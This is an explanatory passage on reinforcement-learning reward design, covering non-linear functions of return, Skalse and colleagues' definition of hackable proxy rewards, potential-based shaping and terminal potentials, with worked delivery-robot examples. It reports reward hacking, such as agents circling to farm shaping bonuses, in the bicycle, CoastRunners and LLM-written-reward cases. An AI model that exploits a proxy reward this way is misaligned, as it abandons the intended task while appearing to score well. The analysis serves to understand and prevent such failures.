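A designer who wants a curved function of the return usually can't produce it by editing the rewards. Suppose the robot delivers three parcels, each with a reward of 3, and the designer wants the proxy return to be the square of the total. The total goes from 3 to 6 to 9, so its square goes from 9 to 36 to 81. The proxy rewards for the three deliveries must therefore be 9, 27 and 45, although the robot does the same thing each time. An ordinary reward depends only on the current step, so it can't vary in this way unless the state shows how much reward the robot has already received.

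Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two ordinary reward functions order all sequences of states and actions the same way, the return under one is a positive affine transformation of the return under the other. Therefore, no standard risk-averse function of the return, such as its logarithm, can be the return of an ordinary reward. It is unclear whether the result holds below 0.5, but designers rarely use discount factors that low.

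The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those the environment makes impossible. There are exceptions if only the possible sequences matter. In a tree-shaped environment, for example, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines the whole history, and the designer can choose rewards that make the proxy return any function of the true return. The robot's three trajectories can form such a tree, and ordinary rewards could then produce the squared returns 64, 144 and 0. Skalse and Abate consider this a poor solution, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the same reward would produce different behaviour in another environment.

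### How to pay it anyway

The designer can pay nothing until the episode ends and then pay f(G), the chosen function of the whole return. Alternatively, the designer can pay it in increments, giving the agent at each step

f(return so far, including this step) − f(return before this step)

These increments sum to f(G) − f(0) because the intermediate terms cancel. In the parcel example, the increments are 9, 27 and 45, which add up to 81. Potential-based shaping relies on the same cancellation, but its potential returns to zero at the end, so the extra rewards don't change the differences in return between trajectories. Here, the proxy return consists entirely of the difference f(G) − f(0) that remains at the end.

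Under either scheme, the agent needs to know its return so far, because the best decision can depend on it. Suppose the proxy return is the square of the true return, and the robot can choose between a certain 4 and an even chance of 7 or 0. If the robot has earned nothing yet, the certain option gives a proxy return of 16 and the gamble averages 24.5, so it should gamble. If it has already earned 12, the certain option gives 256 and the gamble averages 252.5, so it should take the certain 4.

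Adding the total reward so far to the state solves this. The agent doesn't need to remember anything else about the past. According to *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for any policy that uses the full history, there is one that uses only the current state and total, and reaches the same states and totals with the same probabilities.

Discounting complicates the bookkeeping. Pires and colleagues give the agent a running quantity called the stock, which starts at a chosen value c₀ and changes with each reward r:

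cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁)/γ

Dividing by γ keeps past rewards in the same units as the rewards still to come. Their Theorem 20 then gives the reward for each step:

αf(cₜ₊₁) − f(cₜ) + (1 − α)f(0)

Here α is the discount factor for the new rewards, which may differ from γ. Without discounting, both equal 1 and the formula reduces to the simple increments above. With discounting, the formula works only if f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0) for every stock c. This means that multiplying all the stakes by γ must not change which gamble has the higher expected value of f. Squaring satisfies this condition with α = γ², so the method can be used for squared returns in tasks of limited length. An exponential function does not satisfy it, because its ranking of gambles can change with the size of the stakes. For discounted tasks without a time limit, f must also have a bounded slope.

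The idea of recording past reward came from finance-style measures of risk. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), Bäuerle and Ott introduced the stock in 2011 to optimise conditional value-at-risk, the average result in, say, the worst 5% of cases. This measure is not the average of any function of the return, but Bäuerle and Ott showed that a suitable starting stock turns the problem into optimising such an average. Bäuerle and Rieder extended the approach to general utility functions in 2014. Later work still has to deal with sparse rewards, and in 2026 Muni and others proposed spreading the reward over time.

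Pires and colleagues also tested an agent that needs no redesigned reward. It receives the stock as an extra input, learns the whole distribution of future returns, and applies f when it compares actions. They trained it in small grid worlds and in the Atari game Pong, where a single trained agent could reach different final scores on request. In the grid worlds, training episodes had to start with many different stocks so that the agent learned what to do with each.

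Unlike an ordinary policy, a policy that depends on the return so far still needs reward information after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that a learned model of the rewards could supply this information. If people rated the condition of each parcel during the robot's training, either they must keep rating parcels after deployment or the robot must estimate the ratings itself, and errors in its estimates will affect its decisions.

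### Squashing the estimates of future reward

Atari researchers used a curve to shrink the values that a neural network has to predict, because learning becomes unstable when those values vary too much. Many of their agents learn an action value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The standard Bellman update sets Q(s, a) to the average of the immediate reward plus γ times the highest action value in the next state.

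Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, introduced a transformed Bellman operator, which stores the values in squashed form:

Q(s, a) ← E[h(r + γ · max h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))]

The update takes the highest value in the next state s′, undoes the squashing with the inverse function h⁻¹, adds the reward r, and squashes the result again with h. The squashing function is roughly a square root that treats positive and negative numbers alike:

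h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

The transformation turns 10 into about 2.4 and 1,600 into about 55, so large values shrink a lot but remain distinguishable. Pohlen and colleagues note that with clipped rewards, knocking down one pin in a single-throw game of bowling would be as good as knocking down all ten.

In a deterministic environment, any strictly increasing h keeps the highest-valued action the same, because the update converges to h(Q*), where Q* is the true optimal action-value function. Multiplying by a positive constant keeps it the same even in a stochastic environment.

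A curved h loses this guarantee when chance is involved, because the update averages the values after squashing them. Suppose the robot's lift works 70% of the time. The careful route then has an expected return of 8.4, which is better than the quick delivery's certain 8. But h turns 12 into 2.73 and 8 into 2.08, so the careful route's expected proxy return is 70% of 2.73, or 1.91, and the robot makes the quick delivery.

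The update also may not converge to a single answer. Pohlen and colleagues prove that it does when the discount factor γ is below a limit set by the steepest slopes of h and its inverse. Those slopes are 0.51 and 100, so the limit is 1/51, or about 0.02. Their agent used a discount factor of 0.999, which they acknowledge exceeds the limit. They also acknowledge that even below the limit, the result may differ from h(Q*).

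The agent still beat an average human player in 40 of 42 games. In Bowling it scored 211, compared with 161 for the human. Replacing the squashing with Pop-Art's running rescaling made the overall results significantly worse. But the system had other advantages, including demonstrations by an expert human player, so its scores don't measure the value of the squashing alone. Atari games also leave fairly little to chance, which probably made the missing guarantee less important.

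The operator is a poor choice for a designer who wants a cautious agent. It makes the agent avoid gambles when returns are positive but seek them when returns are negative, because h is concave above zero and convex below it. For example, the agent would choose a 70% chance of losing 12 over a certain loss of 8, although the gamble is worse on average. The update also applies h only to the future return, ignoring what the agent has already earned. When chance events are spread over several steps, the agent therefore maximises neither the expected return nor, in general, the expected value of h applied to the whole return.

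### Unhackable proxies

For designers who want the original return on average, the remaining question is how far a proxy may depart from it before some improvement on the proxy makes things worse. In their paper on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

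Two rewards are unhackable if no change from one policy to another raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. The definition allows ties, so two policies may have the same expected return under one reward and different expected returns under the other. A reward that gives every policy the same expected return is therefore unhackable with respect to any other reward, but it is useless for training. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward trivial.

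The paper illustrates the definition with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The table lists the rewards for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, in that order.

| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Reversed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone beats the bedroom and kitchen by 1 to 0 on the proxy, but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward |
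| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom beat the kitchen by 2 to 1 on the proxy, but lose by 2.5 to 3 on the true reward |

The first two proxies leave out rooms, and the other two ignore differences between rooms. Either kind of omission is harmless only if everything the proxy leaves out matters less, in total, than any difference it keeps. The third proxy, for example, would no longer be safe if the kitchen were worth 3 instead of 2.

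The third proxy is also a simplification, meaning it turns some differences in true return into ties but never separates policies that were tied. The first proxy is not a simplification, because it assigns a higher return to cleaning only the attic than to cleaning only the kitchen, though the two have the same true return.

So far, the robot either cleans a room or does not. If it can also act at random, the two safe proxies become hackable. Under the third proxy, cleaning the attic for certain earns 1 and cleaning the kitchen nine times out of ten earns 0.9. Their true returns are 1 and 1.8, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

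### The mixing argument

This failure is unavoidable. Suppose that neither the proxy nor the true reward is trivial, and that the two are unhackable over all policies, including those that choose a plan at random and stick to it. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. Otherwise, the agent could gain on one reward while losing on the other.

A mixture of the two follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both expected returns rise linearly from their lowest to their highest values. Any other policy π therefore matches one mixture on the true return, at λ = α, and one on the proxy return, at λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which makes the pair hackable. If the pair is unhackable, then, α and β are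 equal for every policy. Each policy lies the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards, so the expected proxy return is a positive affine transformation of the expected true return, and both rewards order all policies the same way.

Applying the argument to the delivery robot gives a gamble that the squared return ranks wrongly. The quick delivery's true return is 8/12, or 67%, of the way from circling's to the careful delivery's, but its squared return is only 64/144, or 44%, of the way. Consider a policy that makes the careful delivery with a probability halfway between these, 56%, and circles otherwise. Its expected true return is 6.7, less than the quick delivery's 8, but its expected squared return is 80, more than the quick delivery's 64.

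An agent whose policy depends only on the current state can't always mix in this way. In a hallway, mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means choosing a direction once and keeping to it, but a policy that chooses afresh at every step wanders back and forth. Skalse and colleagues get around this by describing each policy by its visit counts, the discounted number of times it is expected to take each action in each state. The expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. If a policy gives every action a nonzero probability, small adjustments to it can move the counts in any direction the environment allows. Unless the same directions leave both returns unchanged, some small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other.

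The result holds for any finite environment, whatever its dynamics. It still holds if we consider only policies whose return is within a small margin of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic, with a little random exploration.

### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can use only finitely many policies, and at least two of them have different visit counts, then every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that orders the policies differently. The proof starts from a non-trivial true reward and gradually changes it into its opposite, avoiding trivial rewards. Expected returns change smoothly, so two policies must tie before they swap. At the first tie, the changed reward orders the policies differently from the original but has not yet reversed any pair.

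The deterministic policies of a finite environment form such a set, so the cleaning robot had safe proxies when it could not act at random. The designer still can't freely choose which differences between policies to ignore. One environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. They can be ranked without ties in 24 ways, but reward functions can produce only 12 of these rankings. For one of the 12, a proxy can give the two worst policies the same return and keep the others distinct, but no non-trivial simplification gives the two middle policies the same return.

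### How much the strict definition matters

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It treats both directions of disagreement between the proxy and true returns alike, although a complicated behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return is rarely a problem. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it doesn't matter that its reward would undervalue this. Simple behaviours of the same kind are more worrying, because an agent may learn them early, which makes the proxy look trustworthy, and then abandon them as training continues.

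The definition also doesn't account for how large a reversal is or how likely training is to encounter it. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only reversals that lower the true return by more than some minimum, or weighting reversals by their probability. They also stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. Other researchers have proposed definitions based on correlation.

This leaves more room for a proxy that is monotone over trajectories but not affine. If an agent can choose among three trajectories whose gaps the proxy distorts, as squaring does for the delivery robot, the proxy is hackable over all policies. But when outcomes are certain, a policy that maximizes the proxy still maximizes the true return, and every reversal involves a policy that acts at random. These reversals can matter during training, when agents usually act at random. For example, an agent that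 moves from the certain quick delivery to an even mixture of careful deliveries and circling raises its squared return while its true return falls from 8 to 6. When outcomes depend on chance, the best policy may also change, as it did with the lift.

The curve does no harm if only two returns are possible, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Any strictly increasing function of two values is a positive affine transformation of them, because there is only one gap to preserve. With more values, the damage depends on how sharply the function bends over the range of returns the agent can reach. The same is true when developers apply a non-linear curve to a language model's scores. If the robot's returns for circling, quick delivery and careful delivery were 10, 11 and 12, squaring would give 100, 121 and 144. The careful route would then look better than the quick one if the lift worked more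 than 47.7% of the time, instead of the correct 50%, and a wrong choice between them would lower the expected true return by at most 0.05. With the original returns of 0, 8 and 12, the same mistake can lower it by almost 2.7.

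## Adjusting every step: potential-based shaping

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of this kind to shaping rewards that are not potential-based.

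For example, suppose an agent moves along a row of positions. Each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. Moving forward and back again used to earn −2 in total but now earns 1, so an agent with enough time can repeat the two moves until the total exceeds the 100 for reaching the goal.

The same thing happens when a language model writes the reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* trained agents on shaping functions that Claude Haiku wrote in Python from task descriptions. In one task, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. One function rewarded every forward move with 0.02. The agent walked in circles collecting these rewards and completed the task in only about 5% of episodes.

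Averaged over ten runs, agents succeeded on this task in 2.3% of episodes without shaping and in 58.3% with a shaping function that Haiku wrote in one attempt. The same method lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2% on LavaGap, a task with a dangerous obstacle, and from 27.2% to 19.9% on FourRooms. The researchers then let Haiku revise its functions after short training trials. Haiku received the trial results, a list of common failures and automatic warnings, such as one for when the shaped reward was high but the success rate was low. Success on DoorKey-8×8 rose to 97.6%. It was 87.6% with the list but without the warnings, so much of the benefit may have come from general advice. In a later comparison, the one-attempt prompt included the same advice, and revision brought no statistically reliable gain on either of two tasks with any of three language models.

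Hand-designed and hand-tuned bonuses reached 100% on DoorKey-8×8. Shaping without a guarantee can therefore work very well, but the designer can find out whether it has worked only by training an agent and watching what it does.

### The telescoping sum

Potential-based shaping charges the agent for losing progress as well as paying it for making progress. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds this reward to every step from s to s′:

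F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the row of positions, with no discount, the designer could use potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns an extra 3, but a backward move now loses 3, so the total reward for moving forward and back is −2 again.

To see what the shaping adds to a return, take a trajectory of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

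(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

Multiplying out the brackets gives

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For a trajectory of T steps, it is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term disappears if the final state has a potential of zero. It also disappears in a task that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The return then changes only by the potential of the start state:

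G′(τ) = G(τ) − Φ(s₀)

The table applies this to the delivery robot, without a discount. The depot, where the robot starts, has potential 0, the hall has 6, the lift 8 and the upper floor 10. Every finished episode has a final potential of 0. The quick route passes only through the hall, and the circling robot goes back and forth between the depot and the hall. The last column shows what happens if the designer rewards rises in potential but does not penalize falls, as in the bicycle experiment.

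| Trajectory | Potentials along the way | Shaping rewards | Return with shaping | Return if only rises count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick delivery | 0, 6, 0 | +6, −6 | 8 | 14 |
| B: careful delivery | 0, 6, 8, 10, 0 | +6, +2, +2, −10 | 12 | 22 |
| C: circling | 0, 6, 0, 6, … 0 | +6, −6, five times | 0 | 30 |

The shaped rewards for the careful delivery are 6, 2, 2 and 2 instead of 0, 0, 0 and 12. The robot gets feedback from its first step, but the total is still 12.

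Without a discount, a loop that returns to its starting state earns exactly zero in shaping rewards. Bahrpeyma points out that with a discount, the rewards around a loop need not cancel, but looping still can't raise the trajectory's total shaping reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a state has potential −10. An agent that leaves the state and returns two steps later earns 0.81 × (−10) + 10 = 1.9. Without the loop, it would have earned 10 in shaping rewards from that state to the end. The loop delays those rewards by two steps, which discounts them to 8.1, so the total is still 10.

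The discount in the formula must match the one in the return. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) works out the effect of adding up the shaping rewards without discounting them. With γ = 0.99 and potentials between −m and 0, the plain sum over a 324-step episode can exceed the change in potential by up to 3.24m. An agent that maximises the undiscounted sum would therefore have a reason to prolong its episodes.

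### Why optimal policies stay optimal

Ng and colleagues prove that for any potential, a task has the same optimal policies with shaping as without it. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and a discount factor below 1. It also covers undiscounted tasks if every policy is certain to reach a final state eventually.

The proof starts from the optimal action values Q*(s, a), which satisfy the Bellman equation:

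Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The optimal action values of the shaped task are therefore Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action does not change.

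The same identity holds for every policy, not just the optimal one. If a policy falls 2 points short of the best possible expected return from some state in the shaped task, it also falls 2 points short in the original. This remains true when outcomes are random, because shaping shifts the returns without changing the gaps between them. If the robot's lift works half the time, the careful route still averages 6 and the quick delivery still earns 8. For several agents learning at once, Bahrpeyma reports a corresponding result by Devlin and Kudenko that shaping does not change the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone.

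The theorem allows any potential, but the identity suggests a good one. If Φ(s) equals the best expected return from s, every optimal action in the shaped task has value 0 and every other action has a negative value, so the agent never needs to look more than one step ahead. Designers rarely know these values, so they estimate them. Ng and colleagues used a grid on which each step gave a reward of −1 and the agent moved in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the expected return. On another grid, where the agent had to collect flags in order, the potential also depended on the number of flags already collected.

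The guarantee is relative to the designer's original reward. If that reward already favours circling in a lagoon, as the CoastRunners score did, the shaped reward will favour it as well.

### What the necessity theorem rules out

Ng and colleagues also prove that for each shaping reward that is not potential-based, there is some choice of transition probabilities and true reward for which it leads to a suboptimal policy. The shaping reward may still work in the designer's own environment. Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes misread the theorem as saying that all useful shaping rewards must be potential-based.

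The bonus of 1.5 at every step is not potential-based, but the careful delivery still ranks first in the robot's task. If the time limit rises from 10 steps to 13, however, circling earns 19.5, more than the careful delivery's 18. A potential-based reward does not need to be checked against each environment, because its formula does not depend on how the environment works.

For a single known environment, Skalse and colleagues describe every change of reward that preserves the set of optimal policies. In their paper on partial identifiability, they call a change from R₁ to R₂ optimality-preserving if the designer can assign each state a number Ψ(s) such that, for every action a,

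E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁. The numbers Ψ are the optimal values of the states under the new reward. Optimal actions achieve those values, and all other actions fall short by any amount the designer likes.

This class is much wider than potential-based shaping. For example, the designer can set Ψ to zero everywhere and give a reward of 0 for every optimal action and −1 for every other action. This reward makes learning very easy, but the designer must already know which actions are optimal, and so hardly needs to train an agent. It also discards most information about the other policies, because a harmless detour gets the same −1 as dropping the parcel down the stairs. Potential-based shaping doesn't require knowing the optimal actions, and it preserves every difference in return between policies.

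### Different start states

When all trajectories begin in the same state, the term Φ(s₀) is constant and does not change their order. When the start state varies, its distribution is still the same for every policy, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, E[Φ(s₀)], and preserves the order of policies. The order of individual trajectories can change, as in the earlier example, where shaping subtracted 10 points from the robot's return if it started in the lobby and nothing if it started in the depot.

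The same effect explains why Muslimani and colleagues require equal start-state distributions. If the distributions differ between two groups of trajectories, some start state is more common in one group. If the designer gives that state a large enough potential, that group's average shaped return falls below the other's, however good its behaviour was. This problem can affect anyone who uses shaped returns to pick the best episodes from a log or to test a reward against human rankings. Adding Φ(s₀) back to each return avoids it, as does giving every start state the same potential.

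Shaping can change comparisons of short clips more easily, because a clip can also end in any state. It adds γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start) to the return of an n-step clip. On the robot's careful route, shaping adds 6 for moving from the depot to the hall and 2 for moving from the hall to the lift. Both moves have a true reward of 0, so a person judging the clips by their true return would call them equal.

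This also affects what designers can learn from human choices. Skalse and colleagues assume that people choose according to the noisy formula from the previous section. If people compare only complete trajectories, designers cannot tell, even with unlimited answers, whether the reward behind those answers includes shaping with equal start potentials. If people compare fragments, unlimited answers determine the reward of every possible step.

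### Potentials that depend on actions

To recommend an action rather than a state, a designer can extend the potential to state-action pairs, Φ(s, a), and add γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) to the reward at each step, where a′ is the agent's next action. The discounted sum of these terms also telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action.

Suppose the designer recommends the careful route by giving it a potential of 5 at the depot and the quick route a potential of 0. The careful delivery's return falls from 12 to 7, while the quick delivery's return stays at 8, so the recommendation makes the robot prefer the quick route.

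According to Bahrpeyma, such advice is sound only if it changes how the agent selects actions and leaves the reward unchanged. In the example, the designer would leave the returns at 12 and 8 and make the robot more likely to try the careful route. Bad advice would then waste some attempts without changing either return.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to update a potential as they learn more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that they can do so if they use the potential in force at each moment:

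Fₜ = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The agent arrives in s′ and leaves it at the same time step, t + 1, so the shaping rewards for arriving and leaving both use Φₜ₊₁(s′), and these terms cancel. The shaping total is −Φ₀(s₀), under the same conditions on endings and bounded potentials as before. For a fixed start state, shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies.

Designers can easily get the timing wrong. Suppose the hall's potential rises from 6 to 8 just as the robot arrives there. The correct formula adds 8 when the robot arrives and subtracts 8 when it leaves. If the designer uses the old potential for the whole first step and the new one for the whole second step, the robot gains 6 and loses 8. A trajectory that reaches the hall just as the potential changes therefore loses 2 points solely because of the timing error.

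A similar problem arises in the many algorithms that store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the designer updates the potential of the arrival state but keeps the old one for the departure state, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. If the designer recalculates both with the latest potential, the result is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, so the guarantee holds. But each update gives the agent a different shaped task, and the theorem doesn't establish whether learning will converge.

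What drives the updates also matters. A schedule fixed in advance causes no difficulty, because the designer can treat time as part of the state. If the potential depends on the agent's own estimates or memory, the theorem applies only to a much larger process that includes the agent's internal workings. Bahrpeyma warns against claiming that the guarantee carries over to the original task. Lidayan and others (2025) give a weaker result for potentials that depend on everything the agent has experienced. If such a potential is bounded and only rises during training, the agent's policy eventually comes as close to optimal as the designer likes.

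### Potentials from language and vision-language models

The theorem makes potentials attractive for using unreliable advice, since even a very poor potential leaves the best policy unchanged. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) tested this with simulated robot arms that had to open doors, press buttons and operate kitchen appliances. The agent received a reward of 1 for each step on which the object was in its goal position, and 0 otherwise.

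Their method shows a small vision-language model pairs of images from the agent's experience and asks which image is closer to a goal described in words. A second model learns from the answers to score each image. The method maps this score into the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses it as the potential, so the potential is always smaller than the reward for reaching the goal. They compared this method with adding the learned score directly to the reward and with using the sparse reward alone, over five runs per task.

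| Task | Correct answers | Score used as a potential | Score added directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59% | Faster than sparse reward | Interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 55% | Faster | Faster |
| Open a drawer | 48% | Slightly better | Worse than sparse reward |
| Open a door | 49% | Slightly better | Worse than sparse reward |
| Microwave | 75% | Faster | Faster |
| Stove burner | 70% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
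| Light switch | 60% | Faster | Interfered with learning |

On two tasks, the model did no better than always choosing the first image, which would have been correct 49.5% of the time. On the four tasks outside the kitchen, it chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed. The direct method failed on the stove burner even though 70% of the answers were correct. On the button task, the agent learned faster with the potential-based method than with a reward that people had designed using information the agent lacked.

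Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with an artificial judge whose accuracy they controlled, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level on the door task. The agents learned clearly faster once the judge was about 60% accurate. When every answer was wrong, the agents tended to do worse than the sparse-reward agents early on, but they still learned the task. They later overtook the sparse-reward agents, perhaps because the shaping made them explore more. The cap of 0.9 probably also helped by limiting how strongly a wrong potential could push the agent away from the goal. The method updates its potential throughout training and recalculates the stored rewards, so the agent faces a series of shaped tasks.

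In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model to divide a task into subgoals and to score progress towards the current one from 0 to 1. The potential Φ(s, g) is a multiple of the score for subgoal g in state s. They argue that the optimal policies stay the same however wrong the scores are, and they check this in an environment with three states. The best policy there did not change under four potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the rewards.

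However, their formula adds γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), using the same subgoal for both states even when the agent completes g on that step. The next step subtracts the potential for the new subgoal, Φ(s′, g′), so the terms don't cancel. If the score is 1 for the completed subgoal and 0 for the new one, the agent keeps a bonus. Suppose the bonus is 5 and the robot's plan includes "reach the stairs", which only the quick route passes. The quick delivery then earns 13, more than the careful delivery's 12. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), restores the cancellation. The three-state check could not reveal this problem because its potentials depended only on the state.

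*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a potential for training language models. Its model predicts how many tokens (words or parts of words) remain in an answer and expresses the prediction as a number between −1 and 0. If exactly n tokens remain, the number is −(1 − γⁿ). With γ = 0.99, 100 remaining tokens give −0.63 and 50 give −0.39. A token that cuts the predicted remainder from 100 to 50 would therefore earn a shaping reward of about 0.24.

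The potential rewards progress towards an ending at each token, but the total reward it adds does not depend on the answer's length. A penalty on the whole answer's length, by contrast, would make short answers more valuable. The prediction depends on how the language model currently writes, so Zhang and colleagues recommend training the predictor first, then freezing it. They have not yet trained a language model with this reward.

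### The cost of a bad potential

All these methods rely on the claim that a bad potential cannot change which policy is best. That claim doesn't limit how much a bad potential can harm learning. Suppose a language model wrongly gives the hall a potential of −100. The robot loses 100 when it enters the hall and gets it back when it leaves, so the three returns are still 8, 12 and 0. But an algorithm that updates its estimates one step at a time registers the loss before the matching gain, and until it has registered both, its estimates strongly favor keeping the robot out of the hall.

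Hounwanou and colleagues concede that a bad potential "can slow learning arbitrarily". Their experiment can't show how often this happens, because they switched the shaping off to save computing time. Of the three model-based proposals, only Müller and Kudenko's has evidence from training with shaping on, and that evidence covers small potentials on seven tasks. When training time is limited, an agent may stop long before it finds the best policy, and there is no guarantee that an untested potential will leave it with a better policy than it would have learned without shaping.

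## Adjusting the end of an episode: terminal values, constants and time limits

In potential-based shaping, the potential of the final state does not cancel, because the agent never leaves that state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out the consequences for tasks whose episodes end. For an episode of T steps, the shaped return is

G′(τ) = G(τ) + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

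The agent's actions influence Φ(s_T) by helping to determine where the episode ends, but they cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the start state comes before the first action.

### The potential of the final state

In Grześ's example, the agent is in a state with potential 0 and has two actions, each of which ends the episode. The first gives a reward of 0 and leads to a final state with potential 1000. The second gives a reward of 100 and leads to a final state with potential 10. Their shaped returns are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the action with no reward has the higher shaped return when γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Almost every designer uses a larger discount factor than that. With γ = 0.9, the shaped returns are 900 and 109.

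Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step. This only moves the problem back by one state, because the agent still gains the potential of the second-to-last state on entering it and nothing later takes it away. The fix is to keep the formula on the last step but set the potential of the final state to zero. The last shaping reward is then −Φ(s), where s is the state the agent has just left. This cancels whatever the agent gained or lost from changes in potential along the way. In the example, the two returns go back to 0 and 100.

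A state needs a potential of zero only in trajectories that stop there, and can keep its usual potential in trajectories that pass through it. According to Bahrpeyma, the theorem by Ng and colleagues did not include this condition, and designers must impose it on a learned potential because training does not produce it automatically. Müller and Kudenko impose it in their method with the vision-language model, and it is also why they kept the potential below the goal reward of 1. An agent that reaches the goal from a state with potential 0.9 gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on the last step. If that state had a potential of 2, the agent would get 1 − 2 = −1 for reaching the goal.

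Grześ shows that the final states can also share a nonzero potential C when there is no discounting, because every finished episode then gains the same amount. With discounting, the gain is γᵀC, where T is the length of the episode. For γ = 0.9 and C = 10, the gain is 8.1 after two steps and 3.5 after ten, so the agent has a reason to finish early.

The condition also matters when there are several agents. In one of Grześ's examples, the first agent's opening move leads either to a safe reward of 9 or to a second round, where matching moves give a reward of 10 and mismatched moves give a reward of -10. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better to take the safe reward. But a mismatch becomes an equilibrium if the designer gives that ending a large enough potential.

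Some researchers deliberately use a nonzero final potential. With a final potential of zero, two failed episodes from the same start have the same return even if one got much closer to the goal, so an agent that compares returns learns nothing from the difference. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps the final potentials to continue guiding the agent toward the goal. This may change the optimal policy, so the method needs a further stage to recover the original one. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also starts from the final potential left in the return, which leads to the idea of subtracting accumulated bonuses at the last step.

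### When failure also ends the episode

The rule that the potential is zero at the end of an episode also applies to bad endings, so a negative potential can give a larger shaping reward for failure than for progress. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes an agent that crosses a small grid with a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. One potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to equal −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal the potential is −0.5, so a step into the lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

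Over an episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so reaching the goal is still the better choice because it earns the goal reward. But an agent early in training has not yet learned this. During the first 500,000 training steps, agents with the straight-line potential died in 53% of episodes, compared with 23% for agents without shaping. With a smaller field of view, the figures were 58% and 19%. A potential based on the shortest walkable path raised deaths less, to 29% with the larger field of view and 43% with the smaller one.

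### Three ways of adding a constant

A designer who wants to raise all rewards can add a constant c to every step, add it once at the end, or add a bonus that depends on how the episode ends. Each of these changes preserves the order of trajectories under a different set of conditions.

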